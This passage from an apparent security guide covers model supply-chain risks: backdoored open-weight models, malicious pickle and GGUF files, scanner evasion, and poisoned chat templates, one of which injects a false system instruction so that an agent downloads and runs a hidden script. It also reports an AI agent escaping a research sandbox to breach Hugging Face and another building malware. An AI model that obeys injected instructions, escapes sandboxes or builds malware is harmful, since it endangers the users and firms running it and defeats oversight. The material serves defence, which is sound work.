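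The check is worth doing at a lower rate of backdoored downloads when customers' losses are included. If the firm has a thousand customers who would each lose $1 million, the total loss is about $1 billion, and the check is worth doing even when only one download in 25,000 is backdoored. When the rate is between this threshold and the firm's own, skipping the check saves the firm money but leaves the firm and its customers worse off overall. Economists call a cost that falls on other people, such as pollution, an externality.

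Contracts could shift some of that cost back to suppliers, but common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 provide the work "as is", without warranties, so the fictitious firm can expect to recover little from the builder of its base model. The firm's own customers may likewise recover little from it if its terms exclude liability for the code the assistant writes.

### Buyers cannot see what they are getting

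In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can spoil a market. Only the seller knows whether a car is sound. Suppose sound cars are worth $10,000, bad ones are worth $4,000 and half the cars on sale are bad. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer about $7,000. Owners of sound cars who want at least $8,000 then keep them, which raises the share of bad cars and pushes offers down towards $4,000.

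Open-weight models are free to download, so builders compete for users rather than on price. Users choose by what they can compare, such as benchmark scores, size, licence and the publisher's name. A builder who spends months vetting training data for poison won't necessarily get a higher benchmark score, and users can't reward the extra work because they can't see the security it adds.

Unlike Akerlof's used-car seller, who knows the car's faults, a volunteer who fine-tunes or converts a model may not know that the base model contains a backdoor. Even an honest assurance from that volunteer is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

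Akerlof listed guarantees and brand names among the remedies, but they help only if buyers can tell real ones from imitations. At an industry meeting on software supply chains in September 2024, described in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), one participant said that verifying that a downloaded model comes from its claimed publisher and hasn't been tampered with is an open problem. All the participants agreed that securing the supply chain of large language models should be a priority in its own right.

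Reassuring labels can make matters worse because people tend to trust settings presented as security-oriented, as the user survey in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found. That trust may not have been justified, since the researchers had also been reporting vulnerabilities to the maintainers of model-sharing software and hubs. Such settings also give users no basis for trusting what a model's weights have learned.

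### Whose job it is

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft were the first of several groups to ask companies about this directly, in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020). They visited 28 organisations and at each one interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, though in some small companies these were the same person. All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it.

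Many security analysts assumed that widely used machine learning libraries were already hardened against this kind of attack. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this assumption came from ordinary software, where analysts could expect a large company to have tested its own libraries. Organisations that rented machine learning as a service likewise relied on the provider for this protection, and one said it expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

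*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a study based on fifteen interviews, reports that thirteen interviewees mentioned some defence, and all thirteen named an ordinary measure such as passwords or encryption. Only eight mentioned anything that would hinder an attack on the model itself, and they had often built it into the machine learning pipeline without thinking of it as security. Nine of the fifteen believed that something they already had would serve as a defence.

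People in the field often say that data scientists and security teams each leave model security to the other. These studies are consistent with that complaint but don't quite prove it, since they document people relying on suppliers and on measures meant for something else. More recently, IBM's study found that only 19% of the breached organisations reported that their governance and security teams coordinated their work on AI. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* quotes IBM's warning that this could lead to "blind spots, policy conflicts, and slower response times to security incidents". However, respondents could tick several answers, and some may have coordinated without ticking that one.

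Even a team that accepts responsibility for securing its models may lack the tools or knowledge to do it. Of the 25 organisations that gave Kumar and colleagues a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction instead gives the figure as 25 of 28.) Only five of the 28 organisations in the study had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning.

People seem to fear the attacks they have heard of. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt the organisation most, ten respondents chose poisoning, four chose a backdoored model and none chose an attack on the machine learning supply chain, although the same paper was the example for the last two. The researchers attributed the concern about poisoning to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse within a day of its release in 2016.

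These interviews predate ChatGPT. Of the 28 organisations, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, so the average company was probably less prepared. Newer evidence on individual practitioners is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed only twelve professionals, some recruited through a women's cybersecurity conference in 2023. They found that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on machine learning, but a background in machine learning was not.

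With only twelve people, the evidence for that contrast is weak. The p-values were 0.017 and 0.035 for the two questions about security background, and 0.101 and 0.056 for those about machine learning background. One or two different answers could have moved the 0.056 below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The finding is more believable because larger studies that Kakkad and colleagues review broadly agree with it. Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 practitioners and found little awareness of security threats, because functionality came first. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 and found that many had little exposure to such attacks or to the tools for dealing with them.

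### The case for leaving it alone

Firms that skip these checks may have their priorities right. More than 20% of the organisations in IBM's study reported a breach of an AI model or application, and the most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports similar incident rates for open-source and vendor-supplied models. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI systems, compared with about 60% of all organisations in the study (40% reported having them). A company with only one engineer to spare would probably do better to fix access controls than to search models for backdoor triggers.

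Arif and colleagues' list of real incidents in the machine learning supply chain includes a compromised PyTorch dependency that let attackers steal SSH keys, vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's transformers library, and injection attacks on automated build pipelines. All of these are attacks on code. Attackers have good reason to prefer code, because a malicious file works as soon as somebody opens it, while a backdoor in the weights has no effect until its trigger appears. One interviewee in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* couldn't see what an attacker would gain from such a backdoor.

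There still seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone maliciously planting a hidden trigger in the weights of a model in real use. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues reported none in the wild. IBM's study has categories for "malicious models" and data poisoning among its AI incidents, and ComplexDiscovery gives the average cost of malicious-model incidents as $4.94 million. But the organisations described these incidents themselves, and neither category necessarily involves a hidden trigger.

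How much should that silence count for? It depends on how likely anyone would be to notice. Say that each backdoored model has a probability r of someone finding its backdoor and making it public. If there are k such models and the finds are independent, the chance of a silent record is

(1 − r)^k

If r is 50%, five backdoored models would leave an empty record only about 3% of the time, so an empty record would be strong evidence that there are very few. If r is 5%, there could be 58 backdoored models and still a 5% chance of an empty record. If r is 1%, there could be 298 with the same chance.

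Even 298 backdoored versions would be only about one in 15,000 of the 4.47 million model versions that Protect AI's scanner examined on Hugging Face, which is a fair point in favour of the firms that don't look. But nobody knows r, and it could be far lower for obscure models that no researcher has ever opened. If r were 0.01%, the absence of reported cases would be compatible with almost 30,000 backdoored versions, or one in 150. The comparison with malicious files has the same weakness, since scanners find many of those files partly because they can recognise them.

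Under the invented costs used earlier, the $20,000 check is worth its price to the firm at a rate of one in 125 or higher, or one in 25,000 or higher once customers' losses are counted. The rates of one in 150 and one in 15,000 both fall between these thresholds. These two rates are the highest consistent with the lack of reports, and the true rates may be much smaller. The record therefore gives the firm a reasonable case for skipping the check if it counts only its own losses, but a much weaker one if it also counts its customers' losses.

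Average attack rates also don't show who is most at risk. An attacker would want to plant a backdoor in a popular model or one that a particular victim uses. A coding assistant that can edit files at a thousand companies is a more attractive target than a random file on a model hub. The argument for neglect also applies only to checks that take substantial time or money. Choosing a safer file format takes an engineer a few minutes, so it can be worthwhile even if attacks are very rare.

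### What the rules ask for

The law can change a firm's incentives by making it liable for losses that would otherwise fall on others. Few rules mention poisoned models, and those that do mostly apply to particular uses or customers.

The most explicit rule is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on the training data ("data poisoning") and on pre-trained components used in training ("model poisoning"). The wording on pre-trained components closely fits the fictitious firm, which uses an 8-billion-parameter model from a hub.

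The duty falls on the provider, roughly the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems. ComplexDiscovery reports that an amending regulation in force since July 27, 2026 moved the start to December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I.

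A provider shows compliance mainly through its technical documentation, which must describe the cybersecurity measures, where the training data came from, and any third-party pre-trained systems and how the provider used or changed them. For most Annex III uses, the provider then assesses its own system, and the authorities can ask to see the documentation. Article 15 doesn't prescribe a backdoor test or require proof that a model is clean, and nobody could supply that proof for a model of this size.

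Writing code isn't an Annex III purpose, so the firm's assistant wouldn't normally be high-risk. But if a customer built the firm's model into a product that screens job applicants, the customer would be the provider, and Article 25 would require a written agreement under which the firm supplies the information and technical access the customer needs to comply. A firm that never recorded where its base model came from would have trouble signing that agreement.

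In the United States, the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025, applies to the military's own systems and suppliers. Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide AI security policy that covers threats including model tampering and supply chain attacks. Section 1513 calls for a framework of security requirements for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The framework must address data poisoning and adversarial tampering, and Congress wants it to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which contractors undergo security assessments. The requirements will bind contractors once they are written into procurement rules and individual contracts, which will also define what counts as sufficient evidence.

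The cyber agencies' joint guidance of March 2026 is advisory, although a government department or a large customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. The same is true of NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which extends NIST's general framework for secure software to AI. NIST wrote it for companies that build models, companies that build products around them, and buyers of either. Its recommendations include analysing data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training or fine-tuning, tracking the data's provenance where known, and verifying the integrity and provenance of any externally sourced model before using it.

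| Rule | Whom it binds | What it asks about poisoning and integrity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Measures against data poisoning and poisoned pre-trained components, where appropriate | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment, often by the provider itself |
| US defence authorisation act, section 1512 | The Pentagon | A policy covering model tampering and supply chain attacks | The department's policy and its own testing and audits |
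| The same act, section 1513 | Defence contractors that handle AI, once contracts include the requirements | Protection against data poisoning and tampering | Whatever the procurement rules specify |
| Joint guidance of March 2026 | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it | Management of risks across data, models, software, infrastructure and suppliers | No fixed form |
| NIST's secure development profile for AI | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it | Checks on training data and on acquired models before use | Records that show who checked what, and when |

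Other laws may apply to the firm even if none of these does. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software products in general and requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over the third-party components they integrate, including open-source ones. Its main duties were set to apply from December 2027. But in 2026, a firm that sells a coding assistant to ordinary businesses is more likely to get requests for evidence from a customer's purchasing department than from a regulator. That customer may well base its questions on the NIST profile, and the firm can answer them only if its engineers kept records when they downloaded the model.

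## Choosing a source and inspecting the files

The records a customer may ask for start with a list of the models the firm already uses, which will probably be longer than expected. Engineers can search disks and container images for model file endings such as .safetensors, .gguf, .pt and .onnx, and search source code for calls that download models. They should also check developers' laptops, because tools like Ollama and LM Studio keep their own folders of downloaded models. The list should include adapters and datasets too, since either can come with code.

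For each entry, the fictitious firm should record who published it, which version it is, who uses it and what the machine running it can reach. The last item helps the firm decide what to check first. An old experiment on a machine without network access can wait, but the model behind an agent that runs commands should not.

The engineers then follow the same steps in order for each new model. They confirm the publisher, pin the exact version, store a copy inside the firm, inspect every file, convert the weights to a format that runs no code, and load the result for the first time on an isolated machine. The order matters because an inspection is of little use if the files can change afterwards.

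### Confirming the publisher

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Within weeks, an impostor topped Hugging Face's trending list (*Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face*, The Hacker News, 2026). HiddenLayer, the security company that found it, describes the attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The impostor's model card, the page that describes a model on the hub, was a near-verbatim copy of OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The attacker's only change was to add an instruction to run a script after downloading. On Windows, that script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

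The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says both numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. An engineer who chose models by popularity would have ranked this one above nearly everything else on the hub. In November 2026, attackers faked popularity on a larger scale. Their accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub traded about 340,000 stars among themselves, and they set up 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (hosted demonstrations) that led visitors to malware, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*.

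An official-looking account name proves little by itself. A researcher once registered a Hugging Face organisation under a company's name, and the company's own employees joined it, believing it was official. A link to the repository from the builder's own website is better evidence. A link from the repository to the website doesn't count, because anyone can link to OpenAI. The engineers should also check the account name letter by letter and see whether the hub has verified the account. If the builder signs its releases, a signature is stronger proof than any account name.

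Attackers also claim model names before the builders use them. Malspark, a security research project, scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious ones, from two accounts. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that one of the accounts, Mir2k, had created 14 repositories, 12 of which were empty and named after models that people expected soon. Someone who searched for one of those models on its release day might have found Mir2k's page first.

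All five malicious models were labelled "uncensored". The companies behind well-known models rarely publish such versions themselves, so a buyer usually has no official account to compare with. Buyers have the same problem with the GGUF files that volunteers make from other people's models. The fictitious firm would do better to download the builder's original weights and quantise them itself. This takes some computing time and a check that the smaller model still works well, but it removes one unknown supplier from the chain.

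### Fixing the version

A Hugging Face repository stores each saved change as a commit, with a 40-character hash that identifies the files at that point. Download tools normally fetch the newest version. If the engineers specify a commit hash instead (the "revision" setting in Hugging Face's libraries), they get the same files every time. A label such as "v1.0" is less reliable because the publisher can move it to different files. The engineers should also compute and save a hash of every file they download, so they can check their copies later without relying on the hub.

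Mir2k's two working models show the risk of always taking the newest version. Each file had a Windows program appended after the weights. Software that runs GGUF files never reads that part, so the program stayed inactive. The chat templates were clean at first, but on November 26 Mir2k replaced both so that the models would begin every reply with a command. A user who pasted the command into a Windows terminal would unpack and start the program, which could steal passwords, record keystrokes and give the attacker remote control.

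Reports differ on when Mir2k uploaded the models. ThreatRoundup dates the repositories to November 22. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives November 22 and 24 for the two models, and HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* gives November 14 and 16. All three date the template change to November 26, so the templates were clean for between two and twelve days.

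A firm that had pinned one of the early versions would never have received the trigger, but it would still have had the dormant program on its disks. Pinning preserves whatever the engineers inspected, including anything they missed. It also doesn't control what a script fetches from elsewhere. The fake Privacy Filter's script read its command from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the malware without touching the repository, even for users who had pinned it.

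### Keeping a copy, and the intrusion at Hugging Face

Once the engineers have fixed a version, they should copy it to storage that the firm controls and have every build and server load it from there. The firm's model is about 16 gigabytes, so storing it costs very little. The firm then has to inspect the files only once, its builds keep working if the publisher deletes the repository, and later changes at the hub can't affect its products.

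That last advantage was hypothetical until July 2026, when an intruder got into Hugging Face's own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the entry to a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the hub processed datasets. One let a dataset supply its own loading code, and the other let text in a dataset's configuration run as a template. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, then gathered credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Elastic, a security company, cites public reporting that the agent had escaped from an OpenAI research sandbox.

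Hugging Face said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. About public models, datasets and Spaces, it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. This is a weaker claim, because it depends on where the investigators looked and what the logs had recorded. Hugging Face later found no unauthorised commit, image or package that had shipped through its software supply chain, but Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this doesn't mean the intruder lacked write access.

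Nobody has shown that a hosted model changed, so a firm has no particular reason to discard models it downloaded that summer. A firm that recorded hashes in June can check Hugging Face's account by downloading the same files again and comparing hashes. If the hashes match, those files are the same as they were before the intrusion. A firm without such records can look for a hash that the builder published somewhere else, or for a copy that another organisation made earlier.

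A drawback of internal copies is that corrections and warnings don't reach them either. Faisal writes that after Hugging Face disabled all five models Malspark reported, a copy of one was still available from Ollama's public library with its trap intact. Someone at the firm has to follow takedown notices and compare them with the list of models in use.

### What runs when a model file opens

The engineers now have a fixed set of files to inspect. What they need to look for depends on the format.

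| Format | What happens on loading | What the engineers still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle (often .bin, .pt or .ckpt) | The file can call any function installed on the machine | Everything, before anyone opens it |
| Safetensors | The loader copies numbers into memory | Settings, chat template and code in the files next to it |
| GGUF | The loader reads numbers and settings, and the template runs at each request | The template inside the file, and any data after the weights |
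| ONNX | The software builds a graph of operations | The graph, including branches with no clear purpose |

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, which an interpreter inside Python carries out. Most of the instructions only supply values, but one kind looks up a function by name among the software on the machine, and another calls that function with values from the file. Legitimate model files need both kinds, for example to call the PyTorch function that turns stored bytes back into a tensor, which is a block of weights. An attacker can name a different function, such as one that starts a system command, and the interpreter will call that instead. This happens during loading, so the attacker's code may have finished before the program has a model to run or an error to report.

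Since version 2.6, PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has had a setting called "weights_only" on by default, which accepts only a short list of functions that ordinary weights need. In 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed a flaw in versions up to 2.5.1 that let a file run code even with the setting on, so firms that had turned it on but put off updating were still exposed.

Safetensors does away with the interpreter. The file opens with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and everything after it is numbers. The format also requires the listed tensors to fill the rest of the file without gaps, so the file's length in bytes must be

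S = 8 + h + Σᵢ nᵢbᵢ

Here h is the length of the header, nᵢ is the number of values in tensor i, and bᵢ is the number of bytes per value. If someone appended a program, the file would be too long and the loader could reject it.

GGUF stores its weights as plain numbers too. Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, lists the convenience of a single file among the reasons developers like the format. Having everything in one file is also why GGUF needs more inspection than safetensors. The program that Mir2k attached was 11.47 megabytes, or about 0.2% of a 5-gigabyte model, which is too little to notice from the file size alone. The engineers can find it by calculating from the header where the last tensor ends and comparing that with the length of the file. A clean file has at most a little padding after the last tensor.

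Malspark has released a free tool, gguf-radar, that does this calculation, checks the template and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. According to 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, the tool can examine the two ends of a file remotely, so the engineers could check a model before downloading several gigabytes.

If the builder offers safetensors files, the engineers should use those. If a model exists only as a pickle, they can convert it, but because this requires opening the pickle, they should do it on the isolated machine described below, using a current version of PyTorch with its restriction left on. Afterwards they should confirm that both files hold the same numbers and record both hashes, since the converted file no longer matches anything the builder published. Conversion does not remove any backdoor in the weights.

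### What file scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and displays the results. Its tools include an antivirus program and Picklescan, which looks for dangerous functions in pickle files. It also displays results from a scanner supplied by JFrog, a software security company. These tools catch much crude malware, and an engineer can read the results in seconds, but it is risky to treat a clean result as approval.

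The standard example, now out of date, comes from February 2025, when the security company ReversingLabs reported two models that carried malicious code and had passed Hugging Face's scan. Their author had packaged the files in an unusual way and deliberately damaged them. Python's interpreter carries out instructions as it reads them, so it ran the malicious ones, which came early in the file, before it reached the damage. Picklescan, the scanner Hugging Face used, reported an error at the damaged part and failed to flag the dangerous functions before it.

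Screenshots described in Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) suggest that the models had probably been on the hub for more than eight months. They may not have hurt anyone, because their unusual packaging also stopped PyTorch's normal loading function from opening them, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a proof of concept. Hugging Face removed them and improved the way Picklescan handles damaged files.

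That repair dealt with one trick, but Picklescan has a more basic weakness in that it relies on a list of forbidden functions. ReversingLabs notes that researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, found functions that could run code and weren't on the list. *Models Are Codes* (2024) makes the same criticism of several scanners. They mostly look for particular libraries and function calls without analysing what the code would do, which can lead to false alarms as well as misses. PyTorch's restriction is sounder because it uses a list of permitted functions. That list needs only the few functions that weights require, whereas a list of forbidden functions has to include every dangerous function in every library on the machine.

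Scanners built for pickle are also of little use on other kinds of file. In Malspark's tests, neither antivirus engines nor pickle scanners raised an alert on Mir2k's GGUF files. The fictitious firm can simply reject any model that triggers a warning. Malicious files are so rare that many warnings will be false alarms, but the firm can usually find another model. If there is no warning, the engineers go on to the next check.

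### Code and templates next to the weights

A model's configuration file names its architecture. Hugging Face's transformers library uses its own code for common architectures. For an unusual one, the configuration can point to Python files in the model's repository, which the library won't run unless the engineer sets "trust_remote_code". With that option on, the library downloads the files and runs them before it reads any weights, with all the permissions of the person or server loading the model. Safetensors doesn't protect against this, because the malicious code isn't in the weights file.

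*An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) describes an attack on November 24, 2026. JFrog found an account that had published what looked like a fine-tuned version of a small Llama model. The model's configuration pointed to Python files that collected passwords, keys and other secrets from the server. The attacker had put the same code in two pickle files, and the chat template contained an attempt to break out of the software that processes it. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built the model. The agent's test run had sent its operator's credentials to the public repository.

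The defences worked fairly well against the first model. Current PyTorch blocks the pickle files, and the transformers library processes templates in a restricted environment that stops the attempted breakout. Some servers that run models process templates without that restriction, so the fictitious firm should check which kind it has. Five hours later, the same account published a second model that contained the code but no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. Anyone who loaded it with "trust_remote_code" on would have run the attacker's program. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

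The firm should leave the option off and pick a model whose architecture the library already supports. With so many open-weight models available, this rules out very little. If the engineers need a model that comes with its own code, they should review the Python files as they would any other outside code, keep a copy in the firm's repository and pin the commit. Reviewers have to read each function's code rather than rely on its name. The false Privacy Filter's script began with harmless decoy code that imitated a real model loader, then fetched the malware in a function named as if it verified checksums.

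Chat templates need the same attention. Until late 2026, the case for reading them rested mainly on laboratory work like that of Fogel and colleagues, but Malspark's scan has since found a malicious template outside the laboratory. The second account in the scan, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model aimed at security specialists. If a user's message contained an ordinary phrase such as "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download a script and run it without showing a window. The instruction would have no effect in a plain chat program, but an agent with command-line access might carry it out, and the fictitious firm is selling such an agent. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so what it did isn't publicly known.

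To check for this, the engineers extract the template, which in a safetensors model is in a separate text file or in the tokenizer's settings, and compare it line by line with the one the builder published. Any difference needs an explanation. If they have no published version to compare it with, they can check what the template's conditions depend on. A normal template mostly distinguishes between system, user and assistant messages and handles tool use. Some legitimate templates also search messages for technical markers, such as those around a model's reasoning, but one that searches for everyday words is suspicious. Once the engineers have a template they trust, they can store it as a separate file and have the server use it instead of the one that came with the model, as ThreatRoundup also advises.

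Bad templates are rare, but reading a template before using a model roughly pays for itself, even before counting any harm to customers. According to Faisal, Malspark's scan covered 3,273,389 repositories, and all five malicious models were among the 226,310 repositories that contained GGUF files. That is about one GGUF repository in 45,000. With the invented loss of $5 million from the earlier example, a GGUF repository picked at random would carry an expected loss of about $110, and reading its template takes perhaps ten minutes.

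The figure may be too high, because firms don't pick repositories at random and the five models had only 2,428 downloads between them by November 27 (2,807 at a later check). The download count is an upper limit on the number of people affected. The figure may also be too low, because Malspark looked for suspicious templates and attached data, so its count leaves out anything hidden in the weights.

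### Loading the model for the first time

Even after all these checks, the engineers shouldn't load the model on a laptop or a server that does real work. They should use a disposable virtual machine that has the model files, the software to run them and nothing else of value. It should have no network connection, no access to shared folders and, above all, no credentials. The model that JFrog found searched for the kind of passwords and access tokens that firms routinely give servers to reach databases and storage.

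Cutting the network completely is safer than allowing connections to a few trusted sites. In JFrog's case, the attacker's code saved the stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, using a password that came with the code. A firewall that allowed traffic to Hugging Face so that engineers could download models might have let it through. For servers that do need the hub, ThreatRoundup recommends allowing downloads and blocking uploads. The fictitious firm doesn't need even downloads for a first load, since it already has the files in its own storage.

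Recording the isolated machine's attempts to connect to the network can also help expose malicious code. Loading weights only involves reading numbers from a disk, so it should not require contacting an outside server. Some libraries do check for updates or send usage statistics, however, so the engineers should first load a model they trust and note which connections are normal.

A first load that shows nothing suspicious proves much less, because malware may do nothing during the test and start work later on a real computer. Both the program behind the false Privacy Filter and the one Mir2k attached looked for signs that they were running in a virtual machine or under analysis. The isolated machine mainly limits the harm if the earlier checks missed something. If the files turn out to be malicious, the engineers delete the machine and start again. By contrast, HiddenLayer advised people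 who had run the false Privacy Filter on their own Windows computers to treat the whole system as compromised, wipe it and replace every password, key and login session stored there.

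## Checking signatures and records of origin

The fictitious firm now has a set of inspected files and a hash for each one. The firm can use the hashes to detect later changes, but they don't show who published the files. An intruder who can replace a model in the firm's storage can probably also replace a list of hashes kept there. Digital signatures help with both problems, because an intruder can't forge one without the signer's secret key.

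### Signing a model, step by step

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature that covers all of a model's files together. The signing program hashes every file and lists the names and hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the result as a small separate file, leaving the model's files unchanged.

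*Signing ML Artifacts*, which the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved in September 2025, explains why one signature covering all of a model's files is better than a separate signature for each. With separate signatures, buyers would have to fetch and check every one, and files from different versions could be mixed. An attacker might, for instance, pair new weights with an old template whose signature was still valid.

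To verify the model, the buyer's computer hashes the files again. Let M be the manifest, σ the signature, fᵢ a file on disk and hᵢ the hash listed for it. The model passes if

Verify(pk_A, M, σ) = 1 and H(fᵢ) = hᵢ for every file i

Here H is the hash function and pk_A is the public key of A, the publisher the buyer expects. The choice of A matters most, since anyone can create a key and sign a model with it. CoSAI therefore tells buyers to decide whether they trust the signer before they check anything else. IBM's instructions for verifying its Granite models require the signer's identity to be one particular ibm.com address.

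The buyer also needs to know that the key belongs to A. A large company can run its own system of keys and certificates, which OMS supports, but a key that stays in use for years may leak. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a process in which the developer or automated job signing the model first proves its identity through a login service. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log that accepts new entries but allows no deletions. The publisher ships proof of the log entry with the model, so buyers can still verify the signature long after the certificate has expired.

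PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* also recommends that publishers watch the log for signatures they didn't make. If a rogue insider releases a model as if the company had signed it, the log makes the release visible, but someone at the company has to check the log to notice. Sigstore's claim that the log stops such releases is therefore a little strong.

CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before a program loads it into memory, because its files could change in between. At a gigabyte a second, hashing the firm's 16-gigabyte model takes 16 seconds. Companies that run many servers can automate the check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that does this on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines.

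### One changed line in the chat template

Suppose the firm's model consists of four weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template. Someone with access to the firm's storage changes one line of the template and leaves the weights untouched. Whether verification catches the change depends on what the publisher signed and how the firm runs the check.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
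| The manifest lists every file | Fails, because the template's hash no longer matches |
| The manifest lists only the weights, and the check is strict | Fails, but it would have failed before the change too, because the folder contains unlisted files |
| The manifest lists only the weights, and the check ignores unlisted files | Passes |
| The attacker has also signed the altered model under another name | Fails, provided the firm specifies the publisher it expects |
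| The attacker has deleted the signature | Nothing to check, so the firm is safe only if it refuses unsigned models |
| The template changed before the publisher signed | Passes |

The mistake in the third row is the easiest to make. Sigstore's signing tool has an option to ignore files that are in the model's folder but not in the manifest. An engineer may turn it on to get past a harmless failure, such as one caused by a note left in the folder, and never turn it off again. From then on, a template outside the manifest has no protection. Arif and colleagues' conjunctive attack exploited the same gap when the signatures didn't cover the wrapper and metadata.

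CoSAI also lets buyers verify only the files they use, which makes sense when a hub offers the same model in several formats. The firm's engineers have to include the template among those files. They can compare the manifest with the list of files that the serving program opens, and reject the model if the manifest omits any of them. GGUF avoids this problem because the template is part of the single model file, so any change to it alters the file's hash.

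### Build records, ingredient lists and model cards

An OMS signature shows that a publisher released certain files, but not how the publisher made them. CoSAI also describes signed claims about a model's origin (who made it, by what process and from which inputs) and properties, such as benchmark scores.

| Document | What someone is claiming | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | These are the files I released | The signer |
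| SLSA provenance | This build system made these files from these inputs | Whoever runs the build system |
| AI bill of materials | The model depends on these models, datasets and packages | Whoever compiled the list |
| Model card | The model's purpose, training data and test results, in prose | The page's author, often without a signature |

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for ordinary software that also suits models. Its provenance format has fields for the files produced, the identity of the builder and the "resolved dependencies", meaning the inputs. For the fictitious firm's fine-tuned model, a record written by the training platform would list the base model, the dataset of company code and the training script as inputs, each with its hash. The record is more reliable if the platform writes it automatically and the engineers can't edit it. Even then,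 it doesn't prove that the stated training took place, which is a harder problem.

An AI bill of materials, which lists the components of a product, is most useful after something has gone wrong. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, a firm that keeps these lists can search them for every product built on that model. The two usual formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as ways to list ordinary software components. People often write the lists by hand after the product is built, so they may be incomplete or wrong.

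*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that produces the list during training instead. An engineer submits a job with a model, a dataset and training settings. The system runs the job, records hashes along the way and returns the trained model with a signed CycloneDX list. A buyer can then ask the system to check the signature and compare any file with its recorded hash. These checks depend on one key pair that the platform manages, so anyone who stole the signing key could produce convincing lists for models the platform never trained. The design does allow separate keys for later stages such as deployment.

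Model cards are the weakest evidence. The impostor behind the fake Privacy Filter copied OpenAI's card. A publisher can put the card in the signed manifest or, as CoSAI suggests, include its contents in the signed statement, so that buyers know whose claims they are reading. A dishonest publisher can still sign a false card, but can't easily disown it later.

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for signing models and recording their origin. At the lowest level, a publisher signs the finished model as one opaque package, and an OMS signature is enough. The middle level adds links from each model to the models and other components it came from. At the highest level, signed records also describe how the publisher made the model, and the buyer's systems use these records to accept or reject it automatically. For example, they can refuse any model trained on an unapproved dataset.

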